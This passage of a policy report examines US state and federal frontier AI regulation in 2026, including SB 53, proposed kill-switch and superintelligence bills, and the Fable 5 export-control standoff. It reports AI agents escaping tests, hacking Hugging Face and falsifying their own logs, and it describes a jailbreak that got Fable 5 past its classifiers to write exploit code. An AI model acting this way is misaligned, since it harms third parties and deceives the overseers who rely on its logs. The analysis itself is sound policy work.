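The developer has other duties even when the escape is not reportable. It must send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must not mislead the public about those risks. If the developer promised in its framework to keep test agents isolated, the escape might show that it broke that promise, which is itself a violation.

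### The first real test

The example resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when only California's law was in force. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it voluntarily.

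Snow's conclusion is easy to defend under the first three definitions, since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. It is less clear under the fourth, because METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The agents "were told to hack", in KQED's words, but a test that elicits hacking is not obviously one designed to elicit deception of the developer. The stronger argument for Snow's conclusion is that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but Wiener and many AI researchers believe it did.

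Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is hard to check because no regulator ever had to interpret the bill, and he made it as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress. A shutdown duty would have helped little, because OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Compulsory audits might have helped more. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, argues that work on setting them up could already have started if the bill had become law. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

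The limits of the outside investigation show what an audit requirement could add. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. OpenAI asked them not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, and they agreed. An auditor under Illinois law would have a right to the relevant documents and would have to assess the developer's internal controls, but the law requires no audits before 2028.

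Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said after the hack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level. OpenAI did change its position. In August, a month after the hack, it publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law.

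California has not yet announced a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune reported. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, though it could rest on state laws other than SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By the four-stage test, California's law has created a duty, but there is little evidence so far that it has been used.

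### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

One view of these laws is that people worried about existential risk got at least part of what they wanted. The advocacy groups that sponsored the Californian bills had campaigned on catastrophic risk. The laws apply only to the few most capable models and do not address deepfakes, bias or electricity use, a scope that fits worry about loss of control much better than worry about those other problems. SB 53's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes. Concern about national security could have produced the rules on weapons and cyberattacks, but it is a much weaker explanation for the duty to consider whether a model might evade its developer.

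The other view is that legislators wrote down what the companies already did. The laws themselves contain good evidence for this, since the findings of both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as best practice. A developer can meet the transparency report requirement by putting the information in the system card it would publish anyway, and it chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. While legislators were still debating the bills, Anthropic published a model framework for them to use.

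But turning a voluntary practice into law can change it. A company could previously abandon its framework at any time. Now it must follow the framework while it is in force, publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason. California and Illinois also protect staff who report serious dangers. Voluntary practice left much for such rules to improve, since a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. However, a developer may still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its justification, and companies have a reason to promise less when the law holds them to their promises.

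The two views are also less opposed than they appear, because the companies' practices did not develop independently of the warnings. CSIS describes governments, companies, academics and campaigners influencing one another from late 2023, often through the same few people. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped to write the EU's code of practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the states later introduced a similar legal requirement. If warnings of catastrophe helped to produce the voluntary frameworks, they also indirectly influenced the laws that copy those frameworks.

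The three state laws address the risk that advocates warned about but leave out most of the remedies they wanted. The laws would probably not exist without the warnings, because no other interest group had much reason to ask for them. Legislators mainly kept the duties that leading companies could already meet, and Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest exception. None of the laws lets a state order a developer to stop training or withdraw a dangerous model. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that when Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech responded to the Hugging Face attack in September, they asked the companies to agree on safety rules among themselves.

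## Congress and the dispute over state law

No federal law requires developers of frontier AI to guard against catastrophe. Members of both parties have proposed one, but by early December 2026 neither chamber had voted on any of the main bills. The only binding American rules on frontier safety are state laws, so much of the dispute in Washington has been about pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

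### Why Congress has passed nothing

Republicans control both chambers until January 2027, and their leaders decide which bills come to a vote. In mid-September, days after the warnings from AI company staff, Speaker Mike Johnson said that concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He wanted companies to regulate themselves, and argued that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium. Senate leaders were little more eager to regulate AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, questioned whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch approach and was not part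 of the negotiations.

AI safety also competes with Congress's other work. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work such as election security and the budget, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, also quotes Mark Warner, a Democrat, as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had not led Congress to schedule a vote on the bills.

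Even a bill that passed Congress would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump opposes new restrictions and says the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. It does have some power, since the Commerce Department temporarily kept Anthropic from releasing its Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities. But the department had to use an export law, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called embarrassing, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Because export law was designed for foreign trade, it is a weak basis for stopping a dangerous model, particularly one that a company uses only internally.

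### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain broadband funds. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

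The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to lose. The vote was not mainly about existential risk. Blackburn wanted states to be able to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate, at least until Congress did so. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also objected to the moratorium. Groups concerned about catastrophe campaigned against it too, but it would very probably have failed without their campaign.

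Supporters of pre-emption tried again in September 2025 with a House bill for a temporary moratorium. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) shows that the bill went to 12 committees and has not moved since that December. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he used it to put pressure on states. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt conflicting state rules but spare those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states'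 own use of AI. New York and Illinois still completed their frontier laws afterwards.

The advisers' proposal became the White House legislative framework of March 2026. According to the Associated Press's summary, besides pre-emption, it called on Congress to protect children, prevent electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these items deals with a model that escapes its developer's control. The administration was therefore asking Congress to limit the states' power over AI without proposing a federal equivalent of their frontier safety laws.

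### Whether one national rule would be better

Supporters of pre-emption point out that a frontier model is a national product. A developer cannot sensibly train one version for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest state tends to set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Conflicting rules also cost money, which supporters say the United States cannot afford to waste while competing with China. The federal government also has knowledge that states lack, such as classified information about nuclear and biological weapons.

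The argument about conflicting rules is weaker than it sounds for frontier safety, because a developer can comply with all three state laws at once, even though only Illinois requires audits. The argument is stronger for the hundreds of other state AI bills, and it may become stronger for frontier safety too. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and some of these states may write their own frontier safety laws.

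Opponents reply that Congress would remove the only binding rules before showing that it could write better ones. Cantwell opposes pre-emption if the federal standard is too weak. State laws also put pressure on Congress. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that aggressive state lawmaking was one reason she had become more optimistic about federal rules. If Congress pre-empted the states first, companies would have less reason to accept a federal law later.

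Much depends on whether federal law sets a maximum standard for state laws or a minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act, the broadest of the bipartisan bills, would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, so states could not impose stricter requirements during that time. Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, is now reworking it to pre-empt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal standard, which would leave states free to go further.

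If the original version took effect on 1 July 2027, Illinois would have to delay the audits it plans to require from 1 January 2028 until July 2030. If the federal audits were weaker than the Illinois ones, developers would face only the weaker audits until then. Under Trahan's new version, Illinois could keep its own audits as long as they were stricter.

### What the main bills would do

The bills differ most in when the government could intervene. Congress Docket and Crowell & Moring describe the powers in the first three bills, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the superintelligence ban in detail.

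| Bill | Who acts | Trigger | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Department of Energy | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Emergency order to suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by an AI system | Order to shut the system down |
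| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | 10²⁵ operations for the pause; superintelligence for the ban | Pause, approval before release and permanent ban |

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up classified tests in which experts try to defeat a model's safeguards. The department would also develop ways to contain dangerous systems. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent framework to Congress. According to a copy of the text on Congress.wiki, the options for managing superintelligence include "potential nationalization".

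The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The emergency order goes well beyond anything in those laws. Trahan wants the Commerce Department in charge because the public can see its work, unlike that of the national security agencies. Her reworked version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

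The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would revive the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. Developers would have to report incidents, maintain the technical means to stop their systems, and prepare graded responses, from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. In September 2026, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy announced plans for a Senate bill that would also require a shutdown mechanism.

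These triggers would have worked differently during the attack on Hugging Face. The models were still in testing, so the Energy Department might not have examined them yet. The Commerce secretary's power covers internal use, but the secretary would have had to know about the attack, which OpenAI itself did not know about for days, and conclude that a catastrophe was imminent. The homeland security secretary probably could not have acted, because the damage was far from catastrophic. The proposed pause might have prevented the attack by stopping OpenAI from training the models, but it would also have stopped much harmless work.

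### Whether the superintelligence ban could be applied

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 and 24 September. In between, they narrowed their description of what it would ban.

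Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

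The September summary might have outlawed products that companies were already selling, because current models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, including programming, translation and exam questions. The later wording is less likely to ban existing models, but a regulator would have to decide whether human performance means that of an average adult or of the best specialist, which domains to include, and how to count them. A model that beats most people in 60 of 100 subjects but beats the best expert in only five would be superintelligent by the first standard and far from it by the second.

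The test of whether AI could disempower humanity is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely run the experiment. Casar would therefore also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring list the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. They present these abilities as the definition of superintelligence, but the abilities look much more like the precursors.

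Precursors are easier to test for, but some current models may already have them. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems and falsified their own logs, and AI companies openly use their models to speed up research. Strict enforcement could therefore remove today's most capable models from the market. If enforcement were looser, officials would have to decide how much deception or hacking is too much. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague, which is a serious problem for a law under which a reckless violation could lead to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

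The pause's compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is much clearer. A developer training a model with 70 billion parameters would stay below it with 15 trillion tokens of text (about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations) but exceed it with 24 trillion (just over 10²⁵). However, the threshold is very low for a prohibition. A cluster of 20,000 H100 processors could reach it in about 12 days. The state laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill start at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵ only to decide which models face extra duties.

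The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. If those methods cut the requirement to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. An official could therefore raise the threshold to limit the burden on companies, or lower it to limit dangerous abilities, and claim in either case to be keeping it up to date.

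According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was not already public. Released models could stay in use. Unless it included an exception, the ban on modification would stop developers from retraining a public model to fix a dangerous flaw. The ban would also be hard to enforce for open models, since anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune them on fairly modest hardware.

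The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Hardly any government department is ever fully staffed, so a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked AI could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on who was president, which makes it less of a technical safeguard than it appears.

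### Extinction, hacking and China

The ban is the clearest example of a federal proposal based on existential risk. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" when he introduced it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several AI company employees support the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe". But the sponsors also point to the hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Sanders has warned about harm to democracy and the financial system.

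Sanders's earlier bill shows that the existential argument did not depend on those incidents. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the 2023 pause letter and statements by Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in favour of slowing down. Both men favoured slowing down only if other countries did the same, so their statements are weak support for a moratorium that would have applied only in the United States.

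Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have changed their public justification for their bill, though it would still test AI for loss of control. The text, written almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face, would have the Energy Department help Congress assess whether AI might escape human control or pose "existential threats to humanity". When the senators asked for a vote in September 2026, their letter emphasised damage to cyber infrastructure, according to Solender. By then hacking was a documented problem, and probably an easier one to raise with sceptical colleagues.

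Lieu presents cybersecurity as the main argument for the AI Kill Switch Act. Ten House members from both parties also cited the escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The argument for the FRONTIER Act is more mixed. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, put frontier AI governance in the first part of a draft dated 2 June, more than a month before the attack, so the attack cannot have been the origin of the idea, though it may have won it more support.

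Trahan's new provisions on recursive self-improvement are closer to the warnings of extinction, because they address the mechanism researchers describe in those warnings. Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report unsafe recursive self-improvement, and Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of it until safeguards are in place. Concern about hacking alone would not explain these proposals, since an AI system can threaten computer networks without being able to design its successor.

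Competition with China mostly discourages restrictions on AI. Johnson cites it in opposing a moratorium, and Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry opposed a domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but it would start the domestic pause without waiting for other countries. Congress is more willing to act when restrictions are aimed at China, and leaders of both parties in the House support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

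### The next Congress

Bills that have not become law will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The current Congress is still working on AI, but not on frontier safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill still needs a final vote.

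In November, House members from both parties founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened. A caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, but it could get information to members of Congress faster than in July.

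The committees have that power and are competing for it. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Existing committees have expertise and staff, but dividing the subject among them can delay a bill for a long time. The House version of the superintelligence ban went to the oversight committee and the Senate version to the commerce committee.

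Despite their large new majorities, Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass most bills. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Some Republicans, such as Hawley, Kennedy and Moran, are willing to regulate AI, but they would find it harder to defy a president of their own party over a kill switch than to support one.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is therefore risky. The three-year ceiling on state laws offered the most to Republicans and to companies that want a single national rule. Replacing it with a floor should please safety advocates and help the bill pass a Democratic House, but it gives Trump less reason to sign it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House framework.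 Doing so could produce a law on children and electricity prices much more easily than one on loss of control.

A federal power to halt dangerous models therefore looks unlikely in 2027, unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or because of a worse incident. Reporting duties and audits have a better chance, particularly as part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Democrats will not need the president's agreement to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. They and their allies have already named AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for investigation.

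## What a US president can do without Congress

A president can act on frontier AI within days, but only with powers granted by existing laws, and a successor can undo most of the results just as fast. No US statute gives the president power over AI as an extinction risk. Presidents have therefore relied on laws on defence production and foreign trade, or asked companies to act voluntarily. Apart from Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, they have used four main tools.

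| Tool | Legal basis | Use on frontier AI | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | Defense Production Act | Executive Order 14110 (2023) required reports on large training runs | A president's signature |
| Voluntary reviews before release | The president's general authority over federal agencies | Executive Order 14409 (2026) offers developers government testing | A president's signature, or a company's refusal to take part |
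| Export licence requirement | Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 | A letter from the commerce secretary, or a court ruling |
| Negotiated pledges | None | Commitments of 2023 and the White House Accord of 2026 | A company's change of mind |

### Reports on training runs

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government. The important exception required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological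 sequences. They also had to explain how they protected the model's weights from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests.

Biden based this reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Its best-known powers concern what factories produce, but officials can also use it to demand information about industries that matter to defence. They could therefore learn about AI models in development but could not stop a company from training one, even after it reported an alarming test result.

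Within nine months of the order, agencies had produced guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models and final frameworks on the risks of generative AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). These documents were advisory. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back, which ended its only binding requirement on developers.

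### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Trump's administration returned to pre-release checks after Anthropic built a model that the company considered too good at hacking to release widely. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would share the model, Claude Mythos Preview, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could secure important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). No law required this restriction. Anthropic still limits its models' strongest cyber abilities to security professionals who apply for access, and in October it divided this access into three tiers.

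The more dramatic claims about Mythos call for some caution. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, but Anthropic sells the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests, but that is not evidence that Mythos can break into any system.

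Officials took about eight weeks to respond to Mythos with an executive order, and the order became weaker in that time. A draft that Politico published on 22 May gave the government 90 days with a model, while the final version allows up to 30. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), one industry adviser says Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that Trump signed the final version less than two weeks after calling off a ceremony for the earlier one.

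Executive Order 14409, whose official text is White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the reviews as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberspace.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
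4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who receive the model next, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to partners, though some summaries wrongly say it comes before release to the public. A developer that gave officials access on 1 March could release the model to partners on 31 March and to everyone else whenever it chose. The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs.

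Section 3(c) rules out reading these provisions as authority for a compulsory licence. That reassured companies, but it applies only to Section 3 and does not limit licensing powers in other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Officials discussed it at the White House that week with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, then kept it private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In a letter dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because a published benchmark could show attackers what to aim for. There seems to be much less reason to keep the procedure secret, since small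 developers cannot follow steps they have never seen.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department letter barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

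Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both sides have since described the cause. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

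Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had set its classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said that the jailbreak had only reached into that margin.

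If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new. But the government could reasonably have worried more about what a better jailbreak might release than about the flaws in the report, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that a general standard of recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost every new release in the industry. The disagreement was therefore about how much a small failure in the safeguards indicated the risk of a large one, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that.

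Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a way to score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy the technique is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, which is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to do the scoring.

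The government's conduct also raised suspicions that it held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", a step that Rozenshtein considers legally dubious, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. One person close to the company told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. However, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), though only Anthropic received an order.

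### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by sending an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had often used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein it had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

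Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other regulates military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including Russia and China. The second is a strange basis for the order, which also covered people from unlisted countries, such as a Canadian student and a French engineer on Anthropic's staff.

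A deeper problem is that the law controls exports, and someone who queries Fable 5 never receives the model. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology alone was not a release.

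The department's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can use their access for distillation, which may transfer some of the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. In response, the essay in Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. Engineers can do this with much effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

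Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That would support a ban on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to foreign remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. He called the government's legal position plausible, but he wrote before the letter was public. The essay, written with access to the letter, calls that position "novel and uncertain", which seems more accurate.

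Under Biden, the Commerce Department created an export control category for model weights. That rule might have helped the Trump administration most, but its officials rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

Members of Congress questioned the legal basis for the export controls within a week, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A small company sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, but the legal question remained unsettled.

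### Why the suspension ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

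As a concession, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Both sides wanted the suspension to end quickly, since it lost Anthropic business and could have damaged confidence in American AI generally. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintains, the promises were probably worth more to the government than the classifier.

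Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The standoff may affect other companies for longer. When Trump signed the June order, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether officials might use the voluntary reviews to impose "soft mandates". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, came close to saying so when he told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies can still refuse a review, but the standoff has shown them what might happen to their products if they do.

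At the same hearing, Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. This explains how the government could act three days after the release. It also means a few officials could shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people without showing their evidence to anyone outside. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies.

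Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Safety advocates had asked for something similar when Trump signed the order. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to make the protections mandatory, which it has not yet done.

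### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. The text fills a single page, and each company promises four layers of control:

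- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The areas include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
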